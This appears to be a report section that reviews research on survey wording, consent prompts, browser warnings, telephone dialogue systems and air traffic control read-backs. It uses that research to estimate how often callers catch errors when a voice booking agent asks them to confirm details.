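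Earlier questions also affect answers to later ones. By telephone, 54% of the Cincinnati students thought Japan should be allowed to limit American imports when that question came first. The figure rose to 68% when they had just answered the same question about America limiting Japanese imports, presumably because they wanted to be even-handed. In Mannheim, where the question concerned German imports, it rose from 13% to 31%. On paper questionnaires, the order had no significant effect, which the researchers attributed to students being able to see both questions before answering either.

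A caller also can't hear later questions in advance. If an agent asks "You want to keep the price down, don't you?" and then "So shall I take the basic fare?", a caller who agreed to the first question has to contradict that answer to refuse the fare. Someone who had compared the fares on a screen might never have agreed to the first question. This is again an inference from opinion surveys, but it suggests that a company should test the whole sequence of questions on a call, not only the last one.

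### Accepting a statement or supplying the answer

Survey designers can ask people to agree or disagree with "I am generally a happy person", or they can ask how often people feel happy and offer answers from "never" to "always". The second format is called item-specific because its answers fit the question. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, argue that agree/disagree statements take more work to answer. A respondent has to understand the statement, recognise that it concerns how often they are happy, decide how often that is, and then convert that into "agree" or "disagree". An item-specific question removes the last step.

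It also makes a negative answer clearer. Someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, may rarely feel anything strongly, or may be happy all the time and find "generally" too weak. "No" is just as ambiguous on a booking call. A caller who rejects "You'd like a morning flight, is that right?" might want an afternoon flight or have no preference. Asking "What time would you like to leave?" gets an answer the agent can use.

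Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in two surveys of the Dutch public. Answers to agree/disagree questions were less reliable, meaning they reflected people's positions less consistently, and statements containing "not" produced less reliable answers than statements without it. In an earlier laboratory experiment the researchers cite, people misjudged 35% of statements such as "6 is not an even number", compared with 2% of affirmative ones. A confirmation like "You're not leaving before Thursday, correct?" therefore adds an avoidable risk that even an attentive caller will answer wrongly.

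Researchers disagree about the advantage of item-specific questions. Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, examined these questions after the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, had adopted them. They did not find that the questions generally produced better answers. Saris and colleagues note that studies from before 2005 had also disagreed.

Differences in who agrees may explain part of the disagreement. Saris and colleagues suggest that people may agree most often when they have no real opinion. If so, an item-specific question will only spread their meaningless answers over several options, where they are harder to spot. For voice agents, such questions would then help only with details the caller already knows, such as the departure date.

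### One wrong date, five questions

Suppose a caller asks to leave on Tuesday the 9th, and the agent records Thursday the 11th. Before booking, the agent could check the date in any of these ways:

| Type of question | What the agent asks | What a caller can say without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Leading yes/no | "So you're leaving on Thursday the 11th, right?" | "Right" |
| Neutral yes/no | "Is Thursday the 11th the day you want to leave, yes or no?" | "Yes" |
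| Choice of two | "Are you leaving on Thursday the 11th or Tuesday the 9th?" | Either date |
| Open | "What date are you leaving?" | Nothing useful |
| With "not sure" | "I have Thursday the 11th. Is that right, wrong, or are you not sure?" | "Right" |

No experiment in this section tested these questions on callers, so the predictions below are inferences.

Leading confirmation prompts, such as those ending in "right?", are probably the worst kind. The closest evidence comes from comparing questions worded with "something" and "anything", where a slight lean towards one answer kept patients from mentioning things they had written down minutes earlier. It is unknown how much "right?" adds to people's ordinary tendency to agree.

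Neutral wording doesn't remove that tendency. In health interviews by Conrad and colleagues, the yes/no follow-ups didn't end in "right?", but people still accepted many unlikely interpretations of their own answers. About three-quarters of the rejections were a plain "no", without the correct interpretation. If a user says "no" to Thursday, the agent likewise learns that something is wrong but still has to ask for the right date.

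A caller offered two dates can't just answer "yes", and the evidence on spoken order suggests that the order of the dates hardly matters. The bigger risk is that neither date is right. When Bishop and colleagues asked the Cincinnati students by telephone what they most wanted in a job, about 44% of those who answered in their own words named something outside the researchers' five options, most often simply liking the work. Students who heard the list all chose from it. Half of them picked "a feeling of accomplishment", which only 16% had volunteered in the open version, though some of that gap may reflect how the researchers classified the open answers. Callers know their travel date more firmly than students know what they want from work, and would often object to two wrong dates. But the agent needs a good reason to suspect Tuesday before offering it as an option, and if it has one, an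 open question might work better.

The open question should catch the most wrong dates. In Conrad and colleagues' interviews, people gave an interpretation other than the researchers' unlikely one in 74% of answers to open follow-ups and 13% of answers to yes/no follow-ups. On a booking call, the check works only if the agent compares the new answer with its record and asks about any mismatch. An agent that misheard "Tuesday" as "Thursday" may do so again, so it helps to ask for the date as well as the weekday. Callers also have to repeat themselves, which would become tiresome if the agent asked the open question about all eight details of a booking.

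The "not sure" option adds little here, because most callers know when they want to leave. It would help an assistant who is booking for a manager and can't remember whether the meeting is on the 9th or the 11th, but only if the agent then holds the booking instead of asking again until it gets a "yes".

The ranking changes if the agent has the date right and the change fee wrong. Asking "What does it cost to change this fare?" would quickly show that the caller doesn't know, but it wouldn't correct the agent, and offering a choice between two fees would encourage the caller to guess. "Are you happy with the change fee, or not sure what it is?" at least lets the caller say they don't know. The agent then has to look up the fee in the airline's current terms instead of repeating its own record.

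## Cookie notices, app permissions and browser warnings

Unlike a survey respondent, who usually hears a question once, someone who uses a voice agent every day may hear "Shall I go ahead?" hundreds of times a year, and may stop listening to it. Most research on this kind of repetition is about on-screen prompts to accept licence terms, give apps access to personal data or turn back from a dangerous website.

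People who approve such requests without reading them may have habituated, meaning they pay less attention to a signal as it recurs. This can happen even when the signal matters. Or they may have reasonably judged that the request is nearly always harmless and not worth their time.

A caller can also have good reason to stop checking. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) values an American's time at 36 dollars an hour, so a ten-second check of a booking costs about ten cents. Suppose a wrong booking costs 100 dollars to fix. If 3% of bookings are wrong, a check that catches every error saves three dollars on average, so it is well worth making. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the check saves ten cents on average, about what it costs, so a caller who stops listening loses nothing on average. The company then can't rely on its customers to catch the remaining errors.

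An experiment should be able to distinguish habituation from reasonable neglect. People who ignore a request because they have judged it harmless should look again when its content changes, but not after a night's sleep or a change of background color. People who have habituated may miss the new content but still notice the new color.

### Dialogs that resemble licence terms

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept without thinking when the dialog looked more like an end-user licence agreement, the legal text people must accept before installing a program. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary both lowered the rate of consent.

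The result for politeness contradicts findings in social psychology. The researchers' data suggested that polite wording did persuade some people, but that a stronger effect outweighed it. They think people had seen so many dialogs with no real alternative to "accept" that they reacted to the familiar look rather than the words. A polite, optional request looks less like a licence agreement, so it may have made people stop and decide.

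A voice agent that ends every proposal with "Shall I go ahead?" may be creating a similar cue. "I can book this now or hold it while you check. Which would you like?" would sound less like a formality, and callers would probably refuse more often. But some of the additional bookings they refused would be correct. Böhme and Köpsell's dialog had no right answer, so their experiment can't show whether the people who refused had thought about it any better.

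### Permissions that few people understood

In 2011, Android phones listed the permissions an app wanted, such as access to contacts, on the last page before installation. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers could assess whether 24 of the 25 people they watched paid attention to the list. Four looked at it, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed.

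About 90% of apps asked for at least one permission. Three of the ten participants who knew about the permission list said they used to read it. One explained, "I used to look...I just stopped doing that". Another participant had worried about apps that asked for her location until she saw how many did. She may have habituated, or she may have concluded, without checking, that the request was normal and therefore safe.

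Reading the list wouldn't have helped most people much. The survey asked what three randomly chosen permissions allowed, and only eight of 302 respondents (2.6%) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Even people who said they had looked at permissions before installing an app answered only 30% of the questions correctly, compared with 19% for everyone else.

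Some of the confusion came from the layout. The permission to make phone calls appeared under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". Almost as many respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls. A fare named "Flex" could mislead callers in the same way.

People also reasoned poorly about what the list left out. The researchers asked the 25 participants whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge, and only nine answered correctly. Of the 21 whose app had no permission to send texts, 11 thought it could send them. They would have had to know that Android had a separate permission for sending texts to rule this out. Callers face the same difficulty when an agent offers a fare for 318 dollars and doesn't mention changes, because only someone who knows that fares can carry a change fee will think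 to ask about it.

Of the 25 participants, Felt and colleagues found two who paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had abandoned an installation because of them. Two others had turned down apps over permissions, but one couldn't correctly explain any of the permissions on the app they discussed and the other explained only two of seven. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a user has understood a request. The researchers recommended that permission requests name the risk instead of the resource, for example "use your data plan" rather than "full Internet access".

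### Browser warnings that most people heeded

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed during ordinary browsing. Malware warnings are for sites that may infect a computer, and phishing warnings are for sites that try to trick people into giving away passwords or other information. An SSL warning means the browser can't verify the site's identity. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked past.

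| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

(The Firefox SSL figure comes from people testing a pre-release version.)

Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list with so few false alarms that the researchers treated the number as negligible. The share of people who turned back, which ranged from 77% to 93%, is therefore close to a catch rate. Earlier laboratory studies had led the researchers to expect far worse. In those studies, more than half of participants typically clicked past SSL warnings, and in one condition all of them did. But in one study, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. People who test a voice agent with somebody else's money may be just as careless, so a company can't assume that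 its customers would have the same catch rate.

SSL warnings are much less reliable. A badly configured server can trigger one, and the browser usually can't distinguish this from an attack. Akhawe and Felt cite research in which a fifth of the thousand most popular SSL sites produced a false warning. Their own data didn't show which warnings were false, so the 70% who clicked past the warning in Chrome may include many people who made a sensible choice.

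In Chrome, the most common SSL error, which made up 56% of the warnings, was a certificate from an issuer the browser didn't trust. People clicked past it 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, which were less than a third as common. About half of the clicks past the common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue, but it could equally reflect experience, if people often met the common error on sites they visited regularly without trouble.

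Part of the gap between the browsers came from how often they repeated warnings, not from users' attention. By default, Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome warned them again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a person who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite its warning. Firefox would record two warnings and a 50% click-through rate, while Chrome would record ten warnings and a 90% rate. Approval rates for voice agents would have the same flaw. An agent that saves a customer's preferred fare asks fewer easy questions, so its approval rate may fall even though the customer is no more careful.

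Extra clicks did little to deter people. People clicked past Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. The researchers suggest that people decide once and then follow through. If callers do the same, a second question such as "Are you sure?" will rarely change a careless "yes".

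Expertise did not make people more cautious either. Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more technical than average, clicked past 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. They may have been confident that they could protect themselves.

Redesigning a warning can change many people's behavior. Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to promote the safe choice with visual cues. After Chrome 37 introduced the new design, the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. This doesn't mean more of them understood the danger, because a design that recommends an action can work on people who don't know why they should take it.

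The most effective warnings interrupted people and recommended a safe action. Akhawe and Felt review a laboratory study of 60 people in which simulated phishing emails fooled 90% of those who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer, 45% of those who saw that browser's interrupting warning, and nobody who saw Firefox's. The malware and phishing warnings were also nearly always right. Stating the specific problem in the main message probably helped too. Chrome did this for SSL errors, and people responded differently to different errors. Firefox left the type of error to a later dialog, where it made little difference.

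A routine confirmation prompt interrupts the user but has none of the other advantages of an effective warning. It appears before correct and incorrect actions alike, and it usually invites the user to proceed. A prompt such as "You asked to come back on Thursday, but this flight is on Friday" would be much closer to an effective warning, but an agent that had misheard the day couldn't give it.

### How attention fades and returns

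Anderson, Vance and colleagues at Brigham Young University studied habituation more directly by tracking eye movements and measuring changes in brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When people see the same image repeatedly, the brain's response to it weakens. In two laboratory studies published in 2016, Anderson's team found that this happened with security warnings, but more slowly when the warnings changed their appearance.

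Those studies each lasted a single session, so they couldn't show whether attention recovers after a break. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline. People habituated substantially less to warnings that kept changing their appearance, by adding a symbol, turning the background red, jiggling or zooming in.

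The team then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the apps' permissions. They heeded the standard warnings substantially less over time. When the warnings changed their appearance, adherence declined more slowly and was still high at the end. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20% benefit from the changes.

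These results are hard to explain as reasonable neglect, because a warning doesn't become more likely to be true overnight or when it jiggles. The red background and the symbol are less clear evidence, since people may have taken them as signs of greater danger.

Experiments with changed content also point to habituation. In one by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, described by Vance and colleagues, people saw the same dialog in rapid succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. People rarely see dialogs repeated this quickly in daily life, although someone who approves an AI agent's commands one after another may come close.

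Habituation can also spread from trivial messages to important ones. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and an fMRI study in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications paid less attention to security warnings that resembled them. This could happen even when people could consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different kind of response, reduced the effect.

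This is an argument against voice agents asking the same question before every action. If an agent asks "Shall I go ahead?" before reading out a message and again before spending 318 dollars, the caller may give the second question less attention. The agent could reserve a distinct sound for payments, or ask the caller to state the return day instead of saying "yes". The sound would also lose its effect if callers heard it on every booking. None of these experiments used speech, and people may get used to spoken permission requests at a different rate.

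### Cookie notices and efforts to reduce them

Cookies are small files that websites store in a browser, often to track people for advertising. European law generally requires consent for this tracking. The notices that ask for it are the most familiar example of consent fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them because there are too many.

The wording and layout of a notice strongly affect how users answer it. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) varied the notices on a German shopping site and observed 82,890 visitors. Many visitors were willing to engage with the notices, especially to refuse. The researchers concluded that fewer than 0.1% of users would actively consent to third-party cookies if notices followed the principles of European data protection law, with tracking off by default and separate consent for each purpose.

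Farronato and colleagues found a very different figure in a study of American volunteers, who installed a browser extension that showed its own cookie notices for a week and carried out their choices where it could. When "accept all", "reject all" and "settings" were equally easy to choose, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time in everyday browsing. Hiding "reject all" behind an extra click lowered rejections by 9.4 percentage points, while changing colors or the order of the buttons had much smaller effects. An extra click had more effect here than on browser warnings, perhaps because people care less about cookies than about malware and will make less effort to get the option they prefer.

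Many participants closed the notice without choosing. Closing it counts as acceptance on most American websites, but 52% of participants thought it meant rejection. Callers who ignore an implicit confirmation could likewise accept something they think they have rejected.

The experiment also tested for fatigue. Half of the participants saw a notice at most every ten minutes and the other half at most every hour, and the difference had no significant effect on their choices. This is evidence against the idea that each additional request makes people more likely to approve. But the experiment may have come too late to detect the effect. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites a warning that participants in such experiments are often already used to clicking "accept", in which case another week of notices would change little.

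Notices take time even when they don't affect choices. Participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each one in everyday browsing. Farronato and colleagues estimate that letting users choose once in the browser would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than showing the best possible notice on every site, mainly because it would save time. An updated version of *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) adds a survey in which a European sample had similar attitudes to privacy and preferences about notices.

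The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Its Article 88b would have let browsers pass on people's choices automatically. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the article in June 2026 after intensive lobbying, according to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026). Nineteen organisations have since asked for its return, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports.

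On 21 October 2026, the EU Council agreed on a more modest position. Websites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and some cookies would no longer need consent (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must still settle its position, which Cornelißen (2026) expects in *Daten-Omnibus* to happen in February 2027, and then negotiate with the Council.

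Both ideas could work for voice agents. A waiting period would stop an agent from offering travel insurance on every call until a tired customer says "yes". A standing instruction, such as "only book fares with free changes", would spare the customer from judging fare rules each time, and software could check each fare against it. But a standing instruction can't specify the return day for next week's trip, so the customer would still have to confirm it.

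### Requests with no error to catch

A cookie notice usually gives an accurate description of what a website will do if the user accepts. Someone who accepts without reading may regret the choice, but they haven't let a mistake through, because they never asked the website for anything different. Researchers can therefore measure how often people approve cookie notices, but not how often they catch errors. Some of the 61% who accepted all cookies in Farronato and colleagues' experiment may not have minded them. Android's permission lists were likewise requests for access, not attempts to carry out the user's instructions.

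Malware and phishing warnings do have a right answer, but the browser supplies it, and users only have to follow it. The Boston caller has to reject Friday just after the software has presented it as correct. A tendency to trust software would protect the browser user and harm the caller, so a 93% success rate with Firefox's malware warnings is no reason to expect callers to catch 93% of wrong bookings.

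The caller knows which day they want to come home, which gives them an advantage over most of these people. Few Android users, for example, knew what "read phone state and identity" allowed. Habituation could still stop the caller from using that knowledge. To find out how often it does, researchers would have to plant an error after people had approved many correct proposals.

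## Reading details back: telephone information systems and air traffic control

The automated telephone services of the 1990s and 2000s made so many errors that researchers could study whether people caught them without planting any. When callers asked for a train or a meeting room, the speech recogniser often misheard them, and the system repeated back the wrong station or time. Air traffic controllers similarly have to notice when a pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly. Both groups know the correct details, so their results give some idea of how high the catch rate can be when people have the knowledge to spot an error.

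### A train to Reuver

In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001) studied 120 calls in which 20 people made set enquiries to two Dutch train timetable services. One service mostly used implicit confirmation and the other used only explicit confirmation. Of the 443 confirmation questions in the main analysis, 145 (33%) contained an error, either because the recogniser got the caller's words wrong or because the system made a wrong assumption, such as that the caller wanted to travel today.

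One caller asked for a train from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system replied, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" The caller answered, "I want to travel at 8 o'clock from Eindhoven to Reuver," without saying "no" or naming a day. The system's next question gave the destination as Utrecht and the time as eight in the morning. The caller corrected both, but the system repeated both mistakes when it asked for the departure station. After another correction, the system asked explicitly whether the caller wanted a train to Zutphen. The caller said "no" and repeated the whole request, and the system went back to its opening question. The caller eventually got the timetable.

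The caller could have accepted the first question with one word, "today", and the system could then have looked up trains to Winsum. To object, the caller had to notice that the question about the day also assumed a destination, leave the question unanswered and restate the destination. Krahmer and colleagues describe this as denying a presupposition (something a question takes for granted), which speakers find difficult. The explicit question about Zutphen was easier to reject because the caller had nothing else to answer.

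The extra effort shows in the replies:

| Caller's reply | Explicit, correct | Explicit, wrong | Implicit, correct | Implicit, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Caller said nothing | 0% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Contained "no" or similar | 0% | 57% | 0% | 15% |
| Corrected a detail | 0% | 73% | 0% | 92% |

Many callers objected without saying "no". Even when the system explicitly asked them to confirm a wrong detail, 37% of replies contained neither "yes" nor "no", often because the caller just gave the right detail. Another 6% contained a "yes" that accepted only part of the question, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel". A voice agent that takes any "yes" as approval would book the wrong station for that caller.

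The 92% in the table is not a catch rate, because Krahmer and colleagues left 44 exchanges out of this analysis, including every one in which a caller accepted a wrong detail, by accident or on purpose. They don't report how many errors callers accepted. But in a later experiment they put the 44 exchanges back and counted any question where the caller accepted an error as error-free. This raised the number of error-free questions by 34, so callers accepted at most 34 errors out of 189, or 18%.

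That later experiment tested whether software could tell from a caller's reply that the previous question had contained an error. The software was right 97% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing that there was no error. The researchers had labelled the replies by hand, so they regarded 97% as the upper limit for a working system. Such a detector would have helped the caller to Reuver, who kept objecting without being understood. It can't help callers who accept an error, because their replies look just like replies to a correct question.

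### Errors that callers let pass

*Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) counted uncorrected errors in 449 calls that user study participants made to RoomLine, a telephone system for reserving meeting rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. Annotators marked the correct value of each detail and whether the caller had tried to fix a wrong one.

RoomLine repeated details in three ways. It could ask an explicit question ("Did you say 10 a.m.?") or confirm a detail implicitly ("starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?"). It also mentioned details in passing, as in "I found 3 rooms Monday between 2 and 4 p.m.", before asking whether the caller wanted a small or large room.

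| How RoomLine repeated the detail | Wrong details | Not corrected in the next reply | Correct details that callers challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit question | 279 | 29 (10%) | 0 of 1,159 |
| Implicit confirmation | 229 | 118 (52%) | 2 of 554 |
| In passing | 457 | 319 (70%) | 11 of 2,725 |

Callers therefore caught 90% of wrong details when the question was explicit and 48% when it was implicit. They almost never challenged a correct detail, so the 90% rate wasn't the result of objecting to everything. That rate is also well above the roughly 71% from the health interviews in Chicago.

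Suppose a caller wants a room from three o'clock and RoomLine records two. It says, "Starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?" The caller, already working out when the meeting will end, says "four" and doesn't mention the starting time. RoomLine's rule was to assume that a detail was correct if the reply contained neither a "no" nor a new value for it, so the system raises its confidence in 2 p.m. to 95%.

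Some of the gap between explicit and implicit confirmation may come from how RoomLine chose between them. It generally used explicit confirmation when its confidence was low and implicit confirmation when it was moderate, though it made a fifth of its choices at random. The errors it confirmed implicitly may therefore have sounded more plausible and been harder to notice. However, in *Confirmation strategies to improve correction rates in a telephonic inquiry dialogue system*, Lavelle, de Calmés and Pérennou (1999) also found that callers to a railway information service seldom contradicted implicit confirmations.

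Some callers who let an error pass had noticed it. They corrected 49 of the 118 errors that they hadn't corrected straight after an implicit confirmation later in the call. Bohus found that callers mostly fixed errors that would have stopped them from completing their task, which he calls critical, and ignored the rest. For example, if RoomLine wrongly recorded that a caller wanted a whiteboard, the caller could still get a suitable room for Friday morning and had little reason to object. Of the 49 later corrections, 47 were of critical errors. Callers never corrected another 14 critical errors.

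This result is reassuring only if callers can correct errors later. At least 61 critical errors (the 47 that callers fixed later and the 14 they never fixed) got past the first reply. Even if all 111 errors that callers corrected at once were also critical, those 61 would be 35% of the 172 total. A reservation system can wait for a later correction, but a voice agent can't if it confirms the return day implicitly and then buys the ticket.

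Callers also failed to correct errors in explicit questions in 29 cases. In most of these, they were trying to move on to something else. Users of SpeechActs did much the same when they answered "Okay?" with their next command.

The system also has to recognise the caller's correction. According to the transcripts, 72% of callers' replies to explicit questions that contained an error included a "no" or similar, but the recogniser detected one in only 61%, because it misrecognised some as other words. Corrections can be especially hard to recognise. Krahmer and colleagues cite a study in which the system misrecognised 16% of utterances that followed a correct recognition and 44% of those that followed an incorrect one, probably because people over-pronounce their words when they repeat themselves. These rates are out of date, since speech recognition has improved greatly. But a company that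 measures its catch rate should still check whether the booking changed, not only whether the caller objected.

Callers may still resist more thorough checking. *Feedback in Database Inquiry Services*, a 1997 paper on the design of a Dutch railway information service, describes users who preferred terse feedback because the fuller style took too long, even though they felt the terse style required more attention.

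### Why 90% may be too optimistic

If callers caught 90% of an agent's errors, three of the 30 wrong bookings in every 1,000 would still go through. Today's voice agents may do worse for two reasons.

RoomLine's explicit questions usually concerned one detail, often one the caller had just given. The agent in the Boston call asks about eight at once. A wrong day in the middle of that list may seem to the caller more like the details RoomLine mentioned in passing. Callers corrected only 30% of those straight away. The comparison isn't exact, because the Boston agent does ask the caller to approve the whole list.

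RoomLine's callers also had good reason to stay alert. About 19% of its explicit questions contained a wrong detail, as did 35% of those in the Dutch calls. A caller who has just heard Reuver turn into Winsum will listen closely to the next question. Users of an agent that gets 3% of bookings wrong have far less reason to listen, and its errors may be less obvious. Someone going to Reuver can easily tell that Winsum is wrong, but a Friday return sounds plausible even when it isn't the trip the caller wants.

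### Controllers listening to pilots

Air traffic control provides evidence on rare errors. When a controller tells a pilot to change height, direction or radio frequency, the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. Aviation researchers call a wrong repetition a "readback error" and a controller's failure to correct it a "hearback error". When a voice agent reads back a booking, it has the pilot's role and the caller has the controller's.

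The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored several studies of recorded radio traffic. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers en route controllers, who guide aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers approach controllers, who handle arrivals and departures. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers en route traffic again, using recordings from June 2016.

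| Recordings | Instructions | Read-back errors | Errors not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, published 1993 (47 hours) | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Approach, published 1996 (48 hours) | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| En route, recorded 2016 (10 hours) | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

Pilots made an error in fewer than 1% of instructions in all three studies. The en route controllers missed too few errors for a precise catch rate, but the approach controllers' 40% miss rate is harder to dismiss. Cardosi and colleagues cite an earlier study of four approach facilities in which controllers corrected only half of the errors. If callers did as well as the approach controllers in the 1996 study, they would miss 12 of the 30 wrong bookings in every 1,000.

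These approach controllers missed 55% of wrong headings (the compass direction to fly) and 50% of wrong speeds, but only 24% of wrong radio frequencies and 21% of wrong altitudes. The researchers suggest that controllers caught more of the wrong frequencies and altitudes because they routinely assign the same ones, so a wrong one may stand out. By the same logic, a commuter who always takes the 7:40 would notice a 9:40 departure, but a wrong day would not sound unusual to someone who flies to Boston once a year.

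Familiarity can also mislead people, who tend to hear what they expect. In one recording, a controller told a pilot to fly a heading of 310 and slow to 210 knots. The pilot answered, "three ten on the speed, two ten on the heading", and the controller didn't react. Both numbers were the expected ones, but the pilot had swapped them. An agent that swapped the departure times of a caller's two flights would pose the same problem, because the caller would still hear both expected times.

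Catching one error doesn't mean the listener has checked everything else. An en route controller told a pilot to maintain 200 knots and gave an altimeter pressure setting of 2997. The pilot read back 300 knots and 2977. The controller corrected the pressure setting, which came last, and missed the speed. If a caller corrects the price at the end of a long list, the agent shouldn't assume the caller has approved the return day.

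A correct read-back doesn't guarantee a correct action either. In the approach recordings, one pilot repeated the right frequency and then dialled the wrong one. Similarly, a voice agent can read back "Thursday" and send "Friday" to the airline.

### What helps a controller

Controllers have several advantages over callers: a duty to listen, standard phrases, training and knowledge of the correct value. All the controllers had all of these advantages, so the recordings offer only some clues about how much each one contributes.

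According to AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*, the FAA requires controllers to ensure that read-backs are correct, but tells pilots only that they "should" read back the important parts of an instruction. A caller has no obligation to check a read-back and may assume that the company is responsible for getting the booking right. Even controllers don't always listen to read-backs. Cardosi observes that their attention may already be on the next instruction, especially when they are busy.

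Controllers also let some discrepancies stand. In the approach recordings, pilots and controllers used different call signs for the same aircraft 79 times, and 53% of these mismatches went uncorrected. The en route figure was similar, and none of those mismatches led to a serious problem, since controllers could also identify an aircraft from their displays and the pilot's voice. Like the callers who ignored the whiteboard, controllers may not have bothered with a correction that seemed unnecessary, even though they had a duty to check.

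Standard phrases should make it easier to compare a read-back with the original, because each item has a familiar form, but the evidence for this is thin. Cardosi found that pilots used non-standard wording in three of the 27 en route errors. There was no sign that the wording caused those errors, though the sample was too small to rule out an effect. It matters more that the pilot repeats the instruction at all, because "roger" alone gives the controller nothing to check. Pilots gave a full read-back 60% of the time in the approach recordings, and Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix report that this had risen to more than 82% by 2004.

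A caller's "yes", like a pilot's "roger", doesn't show that the speaker heard the details correctly. An open question such as "Which day are you flying home?" makes the caller read the detail back, so software checks it instead of a distracted person.

Cardosi rejects the idea that telling people to "pay attention" will reduce errors. She suggests that controllers' training exercises might include wrong read-backs, an idea from a report to an aviation safety scheme. A company could hardly train its customers this way, but it could limit how much they have to remember. En route instructions with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but led to 26% of the read-back errors, and Cardosi advises controllers to put no more than four pieces into a message that a pilot isn't expecting. Pilots made those errors, so they don't show that controllers also miss more in long read-backs.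 But a caller listening to a list of eight details has to remember information, as a pilot does, while also checking for mistakes, as a controller does.

Cardosi describes pilots who make that task harder by reading back their best guess when they are unsure what they heard, hoping that the controller will catch any error. She recommends that they ask for a repeat instead. The same advice suits a voice agent that is unsure whether it heard "Tuesday" or "Thursday". A direct question could prevent an error that a confirmation prompt would catch only some of the time.

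The controller's most important advantage is probably knowing the correct value, because training and standard phrases are of little use without it. A controller has just issued the instruction and has information about the flight on a display. The Boston caller also knows the return day, having chosen it, but may have nothing written in front of them. They hear the 99-dollar change fee for the first time, as a pilot hears an instruction.

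RoomLine's untrained callers caught 90% of errors in explicit questions, while trained approach controllers caught 60% of errors in read-backs. The callers had only one task, usually had one detail to check, and heard errors often. The controllers were guiding several aircraft and heard an error in about one of every hundred read-backs. Workload and the rarity of errors may therefore affect the catch rate more than training does, but the two settings are too different for this comparison to prove it.

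Aviation has responded partly by relying less on speech. Lennertz and colleagues studied the Kansas City recordings before the planned 2019 introduction of a system that would let controllers send routine instructions as text. Frequency changes accounted for half of all instructions and eight of the nine read-back errors, and they were among the first instructions that could move to text. Pilots can still misread a message and controllers can still send the wrong one, but nobody has to remember the instruction. A voice agent could similarly text the eight details to the caller and wait for approval before booking. This would remove the strain on memory only if the caller opened and read the message.

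### Testing callers with planted errors

These studies relied on errors that happened naturally, which is a slow way to measure a catch rate when errors are rare. The ten hours of recordings from Kansas City contained only nine errors. If the controllers had missed one more, the uncorrected share would have risen from 22% to 33%.

A company could measure the catch rate more quickly by planting errors in a voice agent's confirmations. It would need about 100 planted errors to measure a catch rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points. If it planted an error in one confirmation in three, about as often as the Dutch services made mistakes, 300 calls would be enough, but callers would soon learn to distrust the agent. If it planted errors in only 3% of confirmations, it would need more than 3,000 calls, but the result would reflect ordinary use much better.

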